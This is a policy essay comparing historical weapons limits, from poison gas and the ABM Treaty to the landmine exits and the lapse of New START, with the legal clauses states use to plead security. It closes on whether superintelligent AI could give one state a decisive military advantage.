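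The German army had concluded by early 1942 that an atomic bomb would come too late for the war, and had scaled back its support for the work. The Americans learned this from captured papers in November 1944, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, did not slow down. One scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left the Los Alamos laboratory because he thought the reason for the work was gone. He later wrote that those who stayed mostly wanted to see whether the bomb would work, though some hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan.

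Some caution was reasonable at that point, because the papers could not rule out a hidden German project and the Allies did not capture Germany's leading nuclear physicists until the following spring. But the American project had gained a second purpose well before that. Its advisers discussed the Japanese fleet as a target in May 1943, and in September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that they might use the bomb against Japan. Fear of Germany explains why the project began, but not why it went on to test a bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

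Americans began to fear a "missile gap" after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957. American intelligence agencies then repeatedly overestimated how many intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) the Soviet Union would have.

| American estimate | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | Possibly 100 by 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 by mid-1961 |
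| September 1961 | 10 to 25 at that time |
| **Actual number in September 1961** | **About 4** |

The early estimates were based largely on what Soviet factories could produce. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged overestimates by boasting that his country turned out missiles like sausages, when the first Soviet ICBM was so cumbersome that he chose to wait for a better one. Satellite photographs corrected the numbers, but American air force intelligence, whose service wanted more missiles, still put the Soviet total at about 50.

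John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on a missile gap in the Soviet Union's favour. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that there was none. Although accurate intelligence removed the original fear, the United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Desmond Ball, in *Politics and Force Levels* (1980), attributes that total largely to bargaining with the air force and Congress. The build-up gave the Soviet Union, which really was behind, good reason to fear American superiority. It put missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly to make up the difference, and by about 1970 it had more than 1,000 ICBMs of its own.

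### Poison gas in two world wars

In 1899 the European powers agreed at The Hague not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread poisonous gas. On 22 April 1915 German troops near Ypres opened nearly 6,000 cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry it into the French lines. German officials argued that a cylinder was not a projectile, and that the French had used tear gas first. This defence was weak because a separate Hague rule banned poison weapons of any kind.

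Germany feared a long war on two fronts, and its commander, Erich von Falkenhayn, hoped gas would break the trench stalemate. Germany had the world's strongest chemical industry, so a quick reply in kind looked unlikely. Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria, who commanded an army in the west, objected that the enemy would copy gas if it worked, and that the wind usually blew towards the Germans. The attack opened a gap several kilometres wide, but Falkenhayn had not kept enough troops in reserve to exploit it. Rupprecht was right about the wind, and also about the copying, as Britain released its own chlorine five months later. By the usual estimate, gas had killed about 90,000 soldiers by the end of the war.

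A new agreement, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, banned the use of gas in war but not its production, and the main powers entered the Second World War with stocks or soon built them. None of them used gas on the battlefields of Europe as a deliberate method of war, even when they faced defeat. (Germany used poison gas to murder civilians in its extermination camps, where no victim could retaliate.)

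Fear of retaliation did much to keep Germany and Britain from using gas against each other in the Second World War. Germany had thousands of tons of tabun, a nerve agent that the Allies lacked. When Hitler asked about using it in 1943, the chemist Otto Ambros told him, wrongly, that the Allies could probably make it too. In July 1944 Churchill wanted to consider drenching German cities with gas. His military planners replied that it would not decide the war and would lead to gas attacks on British cities. Italy had used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Japan used it in China, against enemies that could not retaliate with gas.

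The limit also survived partly by luck. Britain planned to spray mustard gas on German troops if they landed on its beaches in 1940, but no landing took place.

### The submarine order of December 1941

The United States went to war in 1917 largely because German submarines sank merchant ships without warning, and it later helped write the rule against this. The London Protocol of 1936 barred submarines from sinking a merchant ship before putting its crew and passengers somewhere safe, unless the ship resisted or refused to stop.

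On 7 December 1941, within hours of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, Admiral Harold Stark ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan. *"Execute Against Japan"* (2009), by the historian Joel Holwitt, traces months of planning before the order, and in late November Stark had already told the American commander in the Philippines to expect it. Navy planners knew that Japan depended on imported oil, food and metals, and that a submarine that surfaced to give a warning would be an easy target for an armed merchant ship.

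American submarines sank more than 1,100 Japanese merchant ships and did more than any other force to cut off Japan's imports. The United States had little reason to fear retaliation in kind, because it could feed and supply itself and because Japan mostly used its submarines against warships. Germany and Britain had already stopped following the rule. After the war, the Nuremberg tribunal found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had violated it, but did not base his sentence on those violations, partly because Admiral Chester Nimitz testified that the United States had fought the same way in the Pacific.

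### Biological weapons: one side stops, the other expands

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 without asking the Soviet Union for anything in return. He gave up little by doing so. His advisers thought such weapons slow, unpredictable and unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons. They were also cheap enough to tempt poorer states, so the United States had an interest in making them disreputable.

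His decision made possible the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned the development, production and possession of germ weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly enlarged its programme, partly through a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and Boris Yeltsin did not admit the truth until 1992.

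*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, describes Soviet officials who assumed that the Americans were cheating too. The former American diplomat Raymond Garthoff has suggested that American counter-intelligence strengthened this belief by feeding Soviet agents false reports of a secret American programme. The Soviet programme also had motives other than fear. The biologist Yuri Ovchinnikov had warned Soviet leaders that their country was falling behind in genetics, and weapons work brought his field money it might not otherwise have got.

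Nixon's promise was sincere, and the United States destroyed its stocks. But it gave Soviet leaders no way to verify this, so the promise may have reassured them no more than a false one would have. The United States did not resume its own programme when it learned the scale of the Soviet one, which suggests that it really did have a low opinion of the weapons.

### The ABM Treaty, 1972 to 2002

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against long-range missiles. Each could protect two sites, and later only one. The treaty was meant to discourage each side from building ever more missiles to overwhelm the other's defences, and from striking first in the hope of shooting down a weakened retaliation.

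The two sides agreed only when they were roughly equal. The historian Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, argues that Soviet leaders were not ready to discuss limits until they had caught up. The treaty later survived challenges from both sides. In 1983 American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow one. The same year President Reagan announced a plan for a missile shield that would have broken the treaty if built. The United States protested about the radar but stayed in the treaty, and in 1989 the Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation.

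The weakness of the technology helped. The United States closed its only permitted missile defense site in 1976, within months of completing it, because the interceptors could not have stopped a large attack. An attacker could also add warheads and decoys more cheaply than a defender could add interceptors.

President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the withdrawal took effect in June 2002. He cited the risk that terrorists and hostile states might acquire long-range missiles. The fear had some basis, since North Korea had fired a rocket over Japan in 1998, though it did not test an ICBM until 2017. But Bush had already campaigned against the treaty's limits in 2000, and he announced the withdrawal three months after attacks by hijacked airliners, which no missile defence would have stopped.

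The American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty fits the theory of preemption pressure poorly. The treaty lasted through the years when the United States most feared Soviet missiles and ended when Russia was poor and weak. American leaders no longer expected a Russian build-up in response, or no longer thought one would matter. Russia abandoned the START II arms treaty the day after the withdrawal took effect, but otherwise did little at first. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented new nuclear weapons as the answer to American missile defences. He had other uses for them, but the United States now had to plan against them.

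### The landmine ban, 2025 and 2026

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans the production, use, storage and transfer of anti-personnel mines. Russia, China and the United States never joined. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the convention. According to the Polish Ministry of National Defence's *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence* (2025), the ministers believed that threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and they wanted their forces to be free to use new weapons. Finland followed, and the Finnish Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Finland presented the instrument of withdrawal from the Ottawa Anti-Personnel Landmines Convention* (2025) cites the country's defence needs in a worsening security environment.

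The three Baltic withdrawals took effect in December 2025 and Finland's in January 2026. Poland's followed on 20 February, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Abramson (2026) reports in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that no humanitarian disarmament treaty had ever lost so many members.

The military case for mines is fairly strong. *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026), a paper from an Estonian defence institute, describes how dense Russian minefields along a defensive line of more than 800 kilometres in southern Ukraine helped stop the Ukrainian offensive of 2023. Mines slow an advancing army and push it into places where artillery and drones can hit it. The Baltic states plan to lay theirs only if fighting starts.

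Delval and Rogers also link the timing to the convention's exit rule, under which a country at war cannot leave until the war ends. Ukraine, a member already at war, could not leave. It tried to "suspend" the treaty in July 2025, but the other members rejected this. If Russia's other neighbours waited for clear signs of an attack, it might be too late for them to leave lawfully. This preemption pressure led states to drop the ban earlier than the threat alone would have required.

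These states have since acted differently. Newdick (2026), in *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms*, reports that Finland is restarting domestic production, and Nordic Defence Sector's *FOI says that Finland’s mine reintroduction creates legal hurdles for Swedish forces* (2026) gives the end of 2027 as the date for full capability. Lithuania and Poland also planned to make mines. But Estonia's defence minister, Hanno Pevkur, said in March 2025 that his country had no plans to develop, stockpile or use them and that the region should decide together (Euronews, 2025). Estonia seems to have been motivated more by solidarity with its neighbours than by any need for mines.

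Even Finland had reasons other than fear. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig*, a study by the Swedish defence research agency (FOI), finds that Finland acted mainly because the war in Ukraine had changed its view of Russian tactics. The study also lists political changes in Finland and the United States, as well as Finland's demography and economy, presumably because mines let a small army hold a long border cheaply.

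The exits created problems for allies and weakened the rule elsewhere. Sweden is still a member and reads the ban strictly, so its troops cannot plan or operate alongside Finnish mines, although both countries now belong to NATO. In December 2025 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a policy that would let American forces use mines anywhere in the world, according to Abramson, even though the United States has no Russian army on its border. The exits gave Russia no new freedom, since it had never accepted the ban, and mines on Estonian soil do little to threaten Moscow. In Jervis's terms, mines are close to a purely defensive weapon, so dropping this rule is much less dangerous than dropping a limit on missiles.

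### New START, 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026), Putin had already suspended Russia's participation in 2023 over American support for Ukraine, after which the two countries stopped exchanging data. American officials saw no large Russian build-up above the limits, though they thought Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during part of 2024.

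In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits informally for one more year. Trump first called this a good idea, but by January he was saying that "if it expires, it expires", according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026). *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States never formally answered the offer. In a post reproduced in TWZ's *What The Sunset Of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean* (2026), Trump instead called for a new treaty and complained that Russia was "grossly" violating the old one. This accusation was much stronger than his own government's findings about the limits, although Russia had broken the treaty's rules on sharing data.

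The next day Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, gave two security reasons. Russia has many more short-range nuclear weapons, which New START did not cover, and China's arsenal is growing quickly. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 600 warheads and is producing more. *No Extension of the New START Treaty* (Schneider, 2026) defends Trump's decision and argues that an extension would have made a Chinese war against Taiwan more likely.

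Both concerns are real, but they do not seem to have required the United States to ignore a one-year offer. Lewis (2026), in *The 700 Club*, counts 659 deployed American missiles and bombers and 540 Russian ones in the last figures the two countries exchanged, from 2022. Lewis puts China's total at about 492, or 642 if every launcher were loaded. All three were under 700, so the United States could have kept that limit for a year without giving up anything it had deployed. The best argument against accepting the offer is that it included no inspections and that Putin tied it to American restraint on missile defence.

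Either country could add warheads much faster than it could build missiles. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could load hundreds of weapons onto bombers within days or weeks, and another 400 to 500 warheads onto submarines over many months. Russia could add about 400 to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines. If both loaded everything they could, their deployed arsenals might nearly double. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned the Senate that Russia could quickly pull ahead if the Americans began such a race.

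Ten months after the expiry, no such sprint was visible. Russia's foreign minister said in February that Russia would respect the limits for as long as the United States did. Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reported the same month that the American navy had begun adding missiles to some submarines. The Federation of American Scientists had expected this to take months or years, because the navy had closed four launch tubes on each submarine to comply with the treaty and would first have to reopen them. Reopening the tubes on all 14 submarines would make room for up to 56 more missiles, enough to take the American total from 659 to above the treaty limit of 700 and give Russia a reason to stop respecting the limits.

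The number of nuclear warheads worldwide fell slightly to 12,187, but the Swedish research institute SIPRI found that nuclear states were moving warheads from storage onto missiles and aircraft, according to AFP's *World facing increased nuclear risk, researchers warn*.

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls the promise useful but far from sufficient, since the three countries had already signed a stronger statement in 2022 and were still not negotiating. The United States will not accept limits unless China does too. But China refuses to discuss cuts while its arsenal is so much smaller, much as the Soviet Union did in the 1960s, and wants to build more of the weapons that alarm the United States before it accepts any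 limits.

### Why some limits held

| Limit | Military value of dropping it | Fear of a reply in kind | Could rivals check? | Nearness of the threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gave way** | | | | |
| Gas, 1915 | Looked high | Low | Yes, use was obvious | At war |
| Submarine rules, 1941 | High | Low | Yes, use was obvious | At war |
| Soviet germ weapons, 1970s | Uncertain | Low | No | Distant |
| ABM Treaty, 2002 | Uncertain | Low | Yes, by satellite | Years away |
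| Landmines, 2025 | High for defenders | Low, as Russia never joined | Partly, from members' own reports | Unknown, perhaps years |
| New START, 2026 | Moderate | Moderate | Partly, by satellite | Years away |
| **Held** | | | | |
| Gas in Europe, 1939–45 | Limited | High | Yes, use was obvious | At war |
| American germ weapons, 1969 | Low | Low | No | Distant |
| ABM Treaty, 1972–2002 | Low | High until about 1991 | Yes, by satellite | Constant |

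The nearness of a threat explains little about whether states keep weapons limits. Britain and Germany did not use gas on the battlefield even while each was trying to destroy the other, and the United States left the ABM Treaty in one of the safest periods of its history. Verification does not distinguish the limits that were kept from those that were broken or abandoned either, although its absence let the Soviet Union cheat for almost two decades and believe that the Americans were cheating too.

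Military value and fear of retaliation better explain which limits held and which gave way. Every limit that held covered a weapon that leaders thought had little use or expected the enemy to use in return. In most cases where a limit gave way, breaking or abandoning it offered a real or imagined gain with little risk of a matching response. New START fits this pattern least well, because Russia can plainly respond.

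Nine well-known cases cannot establish a rule, and the entries on military value rely partly on hindsight. Leaders who have accepted a limit also have a reason to call the forbidden weapon useless. Still, the pattern suggests that limits will be hard to maintain on any technology that leaders think decisive, since the victim of a breach might have no time to respond. Ferguson is more hopeful about AI and argues that China should want an agreement now because it is behind and therefore exposed to American attack. However, the Soviet Union was also behind in the 1950s, and it chose to catch up before accepting limits.

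### Security as a reason and as an excuse

Governments almost always cite security as their reason for such decisions, so the claim is weak evidence of their motives. Their aims before the threat appeared and their actions after it shrank are better evidence. The United States continued the Manhattan Project after the German threat had ended, and continued its missile programme after the feared missile gap had gone. Bush wanted to be free of the ABM Treaty before the attacks he cited when he left it. In each case, many of the people involved were really afraid, but the decision also suited armed services, scientists or politicians who had other reasons to want it.

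Finland comes closest to the opposite case, in which a state leaves a treaty because of a rival's threat. It joined the landmine ban in 2012, began to reconsider after Russia invaded Ukraine, and is now paying to build the mines it said it needed. Finland might well have stayed in the convention if Russia had withdrawn from Ukraine in 2024, whereas the Bush administration would probably have left the ABM Treaty even if North Korea had given up its missiles in 2001.

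## What the law allows a state that pleads security

Governments that attack a rival or drop a rule in the name of security often rely on clauses that states agreed on years earlier for such cases. The clauses differ in who decides whether the threat is real, what that party must show, and how long the exception lasts.

### Force in self-defence

The United Nations Charter of 1945 forbids states to use force against each other unless the Security Council authorises it or they act in self-defence. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". A state that uses this right must report to the Council immediately, and the right lasts until the Council has taken the measures needed to keep the peace. *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force* (D'Alessandra, 2026) points out that the state using force must justify it. But each of the Council's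 five permanent members can veto a resolution against itself or an ally, so the attacker's own judgement often stands.

Lawyers disagree about whether a state must wait to be attacked before it uses force. Mary Ellen O'Connell, a law professor quoted in the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran*, thinks pre-emptive strikes are illegal unless the Security Council authorises them. Many others accept force against an attack that is about to happen. They cite a dispute that began in 1837, when a British force crossed from Canada and burned the *Caroline*, an American steamer supplying Canadian rebels. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, later told Britain that it had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

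The Caroline test permits preemption, which lawyers usually call "anticipatory" self-defence, but rules out prevention. According to *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption* (2015), a state claiming anticipatory self-defence must be virtually certain who will attack, when and where, while preventive self-defence requires no such certainty.

Since the attacks of September 2001, a few governments and a number of Western scholars have favoured a looser test, the "last window of opportunity". Michael Schmitt, who proposed a version of it in 2003, restates it in the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (2025). Under this test, a state may strike first if its enemy intends to attack and is able to, and if the state is about to lose its last chance to defend itself effectively, even if the attack is still some way off.

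Opinio Juris' *The "Last Window of Opportunity" Test Is Not the Law* (2025) counts four states that have claimed such a right (Britain, the United States, Australia and probably Israel) and 120 that reject it. The 120 are the members of the Non-Aligned Movement, whose ministers declared in 2019 that nobody should reinterpret Article 51. One joint statement is weaker evidence than 120 separate legal opinions, but the states rejecting the right would outnumber those claiming it even if only a fraction of the 120 were counted.

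The closest precedent for an attack on a technology programme is Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor. The Security Council unanimously condemned the raid that year, and the United States argued that a state is not justified in attacking another merely because the other has the capacity to destroy it.

The political scientist Michael Doyle has tried to make room for rare exceptions, in yet another book called *Striking First* (2008). He was wary of a general licence. According to Columbia Law School's *Doyle Addresses Issue of preemptive Strikes in New Book*, he warned that if every state adopted President Bush's doctrine of preventive war, India might fight Pakistan and China might fight Taiwan. A review from the Cato Institute lists his four standards for judging a proposed attack:

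- Lethality is the number of people likely to die if nobody removes the threat.
- Likelihood is the probability that the threat will come about.
- Legitimacy covers whether the response is proportionate, necessary and properly deliberated.
- Legality concerns whether the threat and the response arise from lawful or unlawful conduct.

The reviewer objects that the standards leave out procedure, such as whether the proper institutions approved the attack. The standards are also hard to weigh against each other. In June 2025, the threat from Iran scored very high on lethality, since a nuclear bomb could kill much of a city, but low on likelihood if American intelligence was right that Iran had not decided to build one. Someone who multiplies lethality by likelihood can justify an attack even when the threat is improbable, if the imagined disaster is large enough.

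### How lawyers judged the attacks on Iran

Israel told the Security Council that its attack in June 2025 had come in the last window of opportunity to stop Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons. Schmitt's test concerns the last chance to stop an attack, so extending it to the acquisition of a weapon is a significant change.

Schmitt thought a lawyer could make a respectable case either way. To defend Israel's attack, a lawyer had to stretch "capability" to include a bomb that Iran might soon acquire and then hide underground, and explain why Israel could not wait for talks between the United States and Iran due two days later. The critic in Opinio Juris notes that Schmitt required an actual capability to attack when he condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and asks whether "near-term" now means a week, a month or a year. Marko Milanovic, a legal scholar quoted by Middle East Eye,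 said most international lawyers reject preventive self-defence altogether and called the Israeli attack "almost certainly illegal".

A minority avoided the question of imminence. Völkerrechtsblog's *Evaluating Israel's Strikes in Iran* (2025) argues that Israel and Iran had been at war since at least April 2024, so the rules on fighting a war mattered more than the rules on starting one. Schmitt agreed they were at war, but thought attacking a new kind of target after a lull in the fighting needed a fresh justification.

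The attack of February 2026 had even less support. *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (Just Security, 2026) reports that even Schmitt, writing with two colleagues before the war began, saw no justification like the one he had considered in 2025. *Over 100 International Law Experts Warn* (Just Security, 2026), a letter from US-based experts, calls the attack a clear violation of the Charter and finds no evidence of an imminent Iranian threat.

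The American government set out its fullest defence of the war with Iran on 21 April, in the State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026). The memorandum treats the war as the latest round of a conflict under way since at least June 2025, and concludes that a state already in a conflict need not show again that force is necessary. It does not claim that an Iranian attack was imminent. The memorandum appeared days before President Trump's deadline to get Congress's approval for the war, according to the Algemeiner's *US Legal Adviser Says Iran War Justified by Tehran’s ‘Aggression’ Over Decades* (2026).

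Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”* (2026) gives two strong replies. First, Trump had announced in June 2025 that the earlier war was over, and in October the State Department listed it among the wars he had ended. Second, the memorandum confuses whether two states are in an armed conflict, which decides whether the Geneva Conventions apply, with whether one of them may attack the other. The capture of a single soldier can be enough to start an armed conflict under the Conventions. If that also removed the need to justify later attacks, rivals who had once exchanged fire could strike each other for years without any new justification.

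A footnote in the memorandum defends prevention more directly, arguing that the last effective chance to protect people from a hostile regime's nuclear attack comes before the regime has the weapon. This argument relies on Iran's declared hostility instead of evidence that it planned an attack.

Several other governments judged the attack less harshly than the lawyers did. Canada and Australia supported it within hours. Chancellor Friedrich Merz of Germany thought it "not the time to lecture our partners". Belgium's foreign minister conceded that the operation broke the rules but called it justified for global security. Spain, Italy and France questioned or rejected its legality, and China and Russia condemned it. So the prospect of being found to have breached the Charter probably does little to deter a powerful state from attacking an unpopular one. These reactions are poor evidence of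 how governments would treat an attack on a major power, because such an attack would put them in much more danger.

The attackers still felt a need to plead self-defence. The United States reported to the Security Council on 27 June 2025, five days after its strikes, and openly stated that its objective was to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium (United States, 2025). The next year it waited ten days to report its attacks. *U.S. Submits Article 51 Letter on 'Operation Epic Fury' to UNSC* (McBrien, 2026) quotes the US claim that these attacks were "necessary and proportionate".

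### Leaving a treaty

Exit clauses in arms treaties require less proof. Under Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which bars most countries from having nuclear weapons, a member may leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty have jeopardised its "supreme interests". It must give three months' notice to the other members and the Security Council and explain what the events are, but nobody has to agree. The ABM Treaty had nearly the same clause with six months' notice, and President Bush used it to withdraw the United States.

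Only North Korea has invoked Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993, then suspended the withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and claimed that only one day of the notice period remained. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that the United Nations has not recognised the withdrawal, and the United States regards North Korea as violating the treaty. The dispute did not stop the weapons programme, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

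A state leaving the landmine convention must give six months' notice and explain its reasons, and if it is at war when the six months end, it cannot leave until the war is over. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons has a similar wartime bar and requires twelve months' notice. Such a bar keeps states from leaving when they are most tempted to, but it can also lead them to leave sooner, while they are still at peace, as it did with some of Russia's neighbours.

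If a treaty has no exit clause, a state can sometimes plead a fundamental change of circumstances under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The parties must not have foreseen the change, and it must affect an essential basis of their consent and radically transform their remaining obligations. Courts apply this strictly. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's attempt to end a treaty on dams along the Danube, although communism had since collapsed in both countries that signed it.

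Finke suggests that Article 62 might apply if a country outside an AI treaty gained a realistic chance of overtaking its members. But negotiators would almost certainly foresee that possibility, which would make the article hard to plead. Finke therefore recommends an explicit exit clause with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond before an outsider caught up. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave the clause out.

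### The trade exception

Trade law gives the best evidence on whether outsiders can review a plea of security. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) lets a government take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The action must concern nuclear materials or military supplies, or be taken during a war or "other emergency in international relations".

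For decades governments mostly treated the security exception as a matter for their own judgement. In 1975 Sweden used it to limit shoe imports, arguing that its army needed boots and that the country could not depend on foreign factories for them.

In 2019 a panel of the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled on the exception for the first time. Ukraine had complained that Russia was blocking its goods on their way to Central Asia. Russia, supported by the United States, argued that the panel had no power to examine a security claim. The panel disagreed and held that whether an emergency exists is a question of fact, and that a government must identify its security interests in good faith and choose measures with at least a plausible connection to them. It still ruled for Russia, because Russia's conflict with Ukraine since 2014 plainly was an emergency.

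The United States lost on the same point in December 2022, when WTO panels rejected its claim that security justified its tariffs on steel and aluminium. It rejected the rulings and appealed to a WTO body that had been unable to hear cases since 2019, which left the rulings without legal force. Also in December 2022, China challenged American controls on exports of advanced chips, and the United States replied that the WTO could not review national security issues. Judges can distinguish a war from an ordinary trade dispute, but they have little power over a strong government that denies their authority to do so.

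### AI rules that stop at national security

Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. The exclusion applies even when there is no emergency and has no end date, and nobody has to give notice or show that a threat exists. The European Commission's first draft, in 2021, exempted only military systems, but the member governments had the exemption widened.

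They had a legal argument for this, since the EU's founding treaty leaves national security to each member state. The word "exclusively" also limits the exemption, so a company that sells the same system to an army and to hospitals must still follow the Act. In 2020, in cases about surveillance, the EU's highest court held that a government cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. Judges might therefore check whether such a claim is justified if somebody brought them a case, but it is hard to see who would be able to when the military work is secret.

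The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its own AI convention for signature in 2024. The convention excludes national defence, and members need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. They are still supposed to respect international law and democratic institutions in those activities, but they do not have to report what they have exempted.

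Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty that would close that gap by restricting governments' own AI work too. Their draft cites Article 51 and would let members use sabotage or force against anyone who is trying to build superintelligence or "imminently intends" to. Except in emergencies, members would first try measures such as sanctions. The attacker would have to publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping, and a council led by the United States and China would review the attack afterwards.

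This draft would make prevention a form of self-defence, because its test is whether the forbidden work is imminent, not whether an armed attack is. Members might agree to that among themselves, but a country that never signed would keep its protection under the UN Charter, which overrides other treaties.

### Do the clauses protect restraint or empty it?

| Legal text | Who judges the threat | Notice or proof | Duration |
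|---|---|---|---|
| UN Charter, Article 51 | The state, then the Security Council | An armed attack, or on many readings an imminent one; immediate report | Until the Council acts |
| NPT, Article X | The state | Three months' notice with reasons | Permanent |
| Landmine convention | The state | Six months' notice with reasons; no exit during a war | Permanent |
| Vienna Convention, Article 62 | The state, though others may object | An unforeseen and radical change | Usually permanent |
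| GATT, Article XXI | The state, with review by a panel | A plausible link to a real emergency | The emergency, except for arms and nuclear materials |
| EU AI Act, Article 2(3) | The state or user, perhaps with review by a court | None | Permanent |
| Council of Europe AI convention | The state | None | Permanent |

Supporters of such clauses argue that without them, governments would refuse to sign, or would sign and cheat. During the NPT negotiations in the 1960s, Italy and West Germany resisted a permanent commitment. The treaty they eventually joined had an exit clause and ran for 25 years before its members made it permanent. Finke likewise expects a state to violate an AI agreement sooner if it sees no lawful way out. About 190 states have joined the NPT and only one has announced its withdrawal, so an easy exit need not cause a rush to leave. But most members had no weapons programme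 to give up, so the NPT is weak evidence that rivals in an arms race would stay in a treaty with such a clause.

The objection to these allowances is that a frightened state judges its own fear when fear or ambition is most likely to distort its judgement. Opinio Juris makes this argument about the last-window test, which it expects to produce both honest mistakes about a rival's intentions and deliberate pretexts. The argument is weaker against treaty exits, because a state that leaves openly at least warns its rivals. The Soviet Union never used the exit clause of the Biological Weapons Convention and instead stayed in and cheated, which was worse.

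A warning helps only if it gives rivals enough time to respond. Japan gave two years' notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited battleships, and Britain began building two new ones the day after the limits lapsed. In Abraham and colleagues' model of an AI race, restraint depends on whether a country can answer a breach before its rival reaches AGI. Four months' notice might be enough while progress depends on new data centres, but not if a state could pull ahead with better software on the chips it already has. The notice could also tempt a rival to attack before the notice period ends.

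The AI Act exempts military AI, so it gives a government no warning or other information about the rival military systems it fears. The government's own military programme also has no duties under the Act that it would need to break. The exemption may have been necessary to get the Act passed, and the Act still restrains a great deal of commercial AI.

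## Whether AI could give one state a decisive advantage

The law leaves it largely to states to judge the threats they fear, so it matters whether the fear behind an AI race is well founded. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so nobody can directly test the belief that it would bring a decisive advantage. But people who hold that belief have described several routes to such an advantage, and critics have examined what each would require.

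### The argument for a decisive lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case that AI could give one state a decisive advantage in "The Free World Must Prevail," a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He expects superintelligence to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human ones, and to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He cites the 1991 Gulf War as a precedent. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, was well dug in, and roughly matched the American-led coalition in troops and tanks, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000.

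Hendrycks and colleagues go further, comparing a state that alone possessed superintelligence to the conquistadors who faced the Aztecs. Amadori and colleagues quote this passage.

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's in the Gulf War, and that after a rapid intelligence explosion a lead of "mere months" might be enough. His figures better support the longer lead. If a century of progress takes ten years, a lead of two or three years equals 20 to 30 years of military technology, which was the gap in the Gulf War, while a six-month lead equals only five years. A lead of months would be enough only if progress were several times faster still, or if the first superintelligence disabled a rival before anyone had built new weapons, for example by hacking.

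Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, which makes the Gulf War a poor guide to a contest between the United States and China.

### Why nuclear weapons are the main obstacle

Fearon, the bargaining theorist, answers claims that AI could give one state a decisive advantage in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy. Before 1945, a state like this would have been almost helpless against a great power unless another great power protected it. Today the United States cannot safely invade North Korea and has not been able to make it give up its nuclear weapons.

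Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, make a similar point about Russia in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. American conventional forces are far superior to Russia's, but when Russia cares enough about an issue, it can threaten steps that raise the risk of nuclear war.

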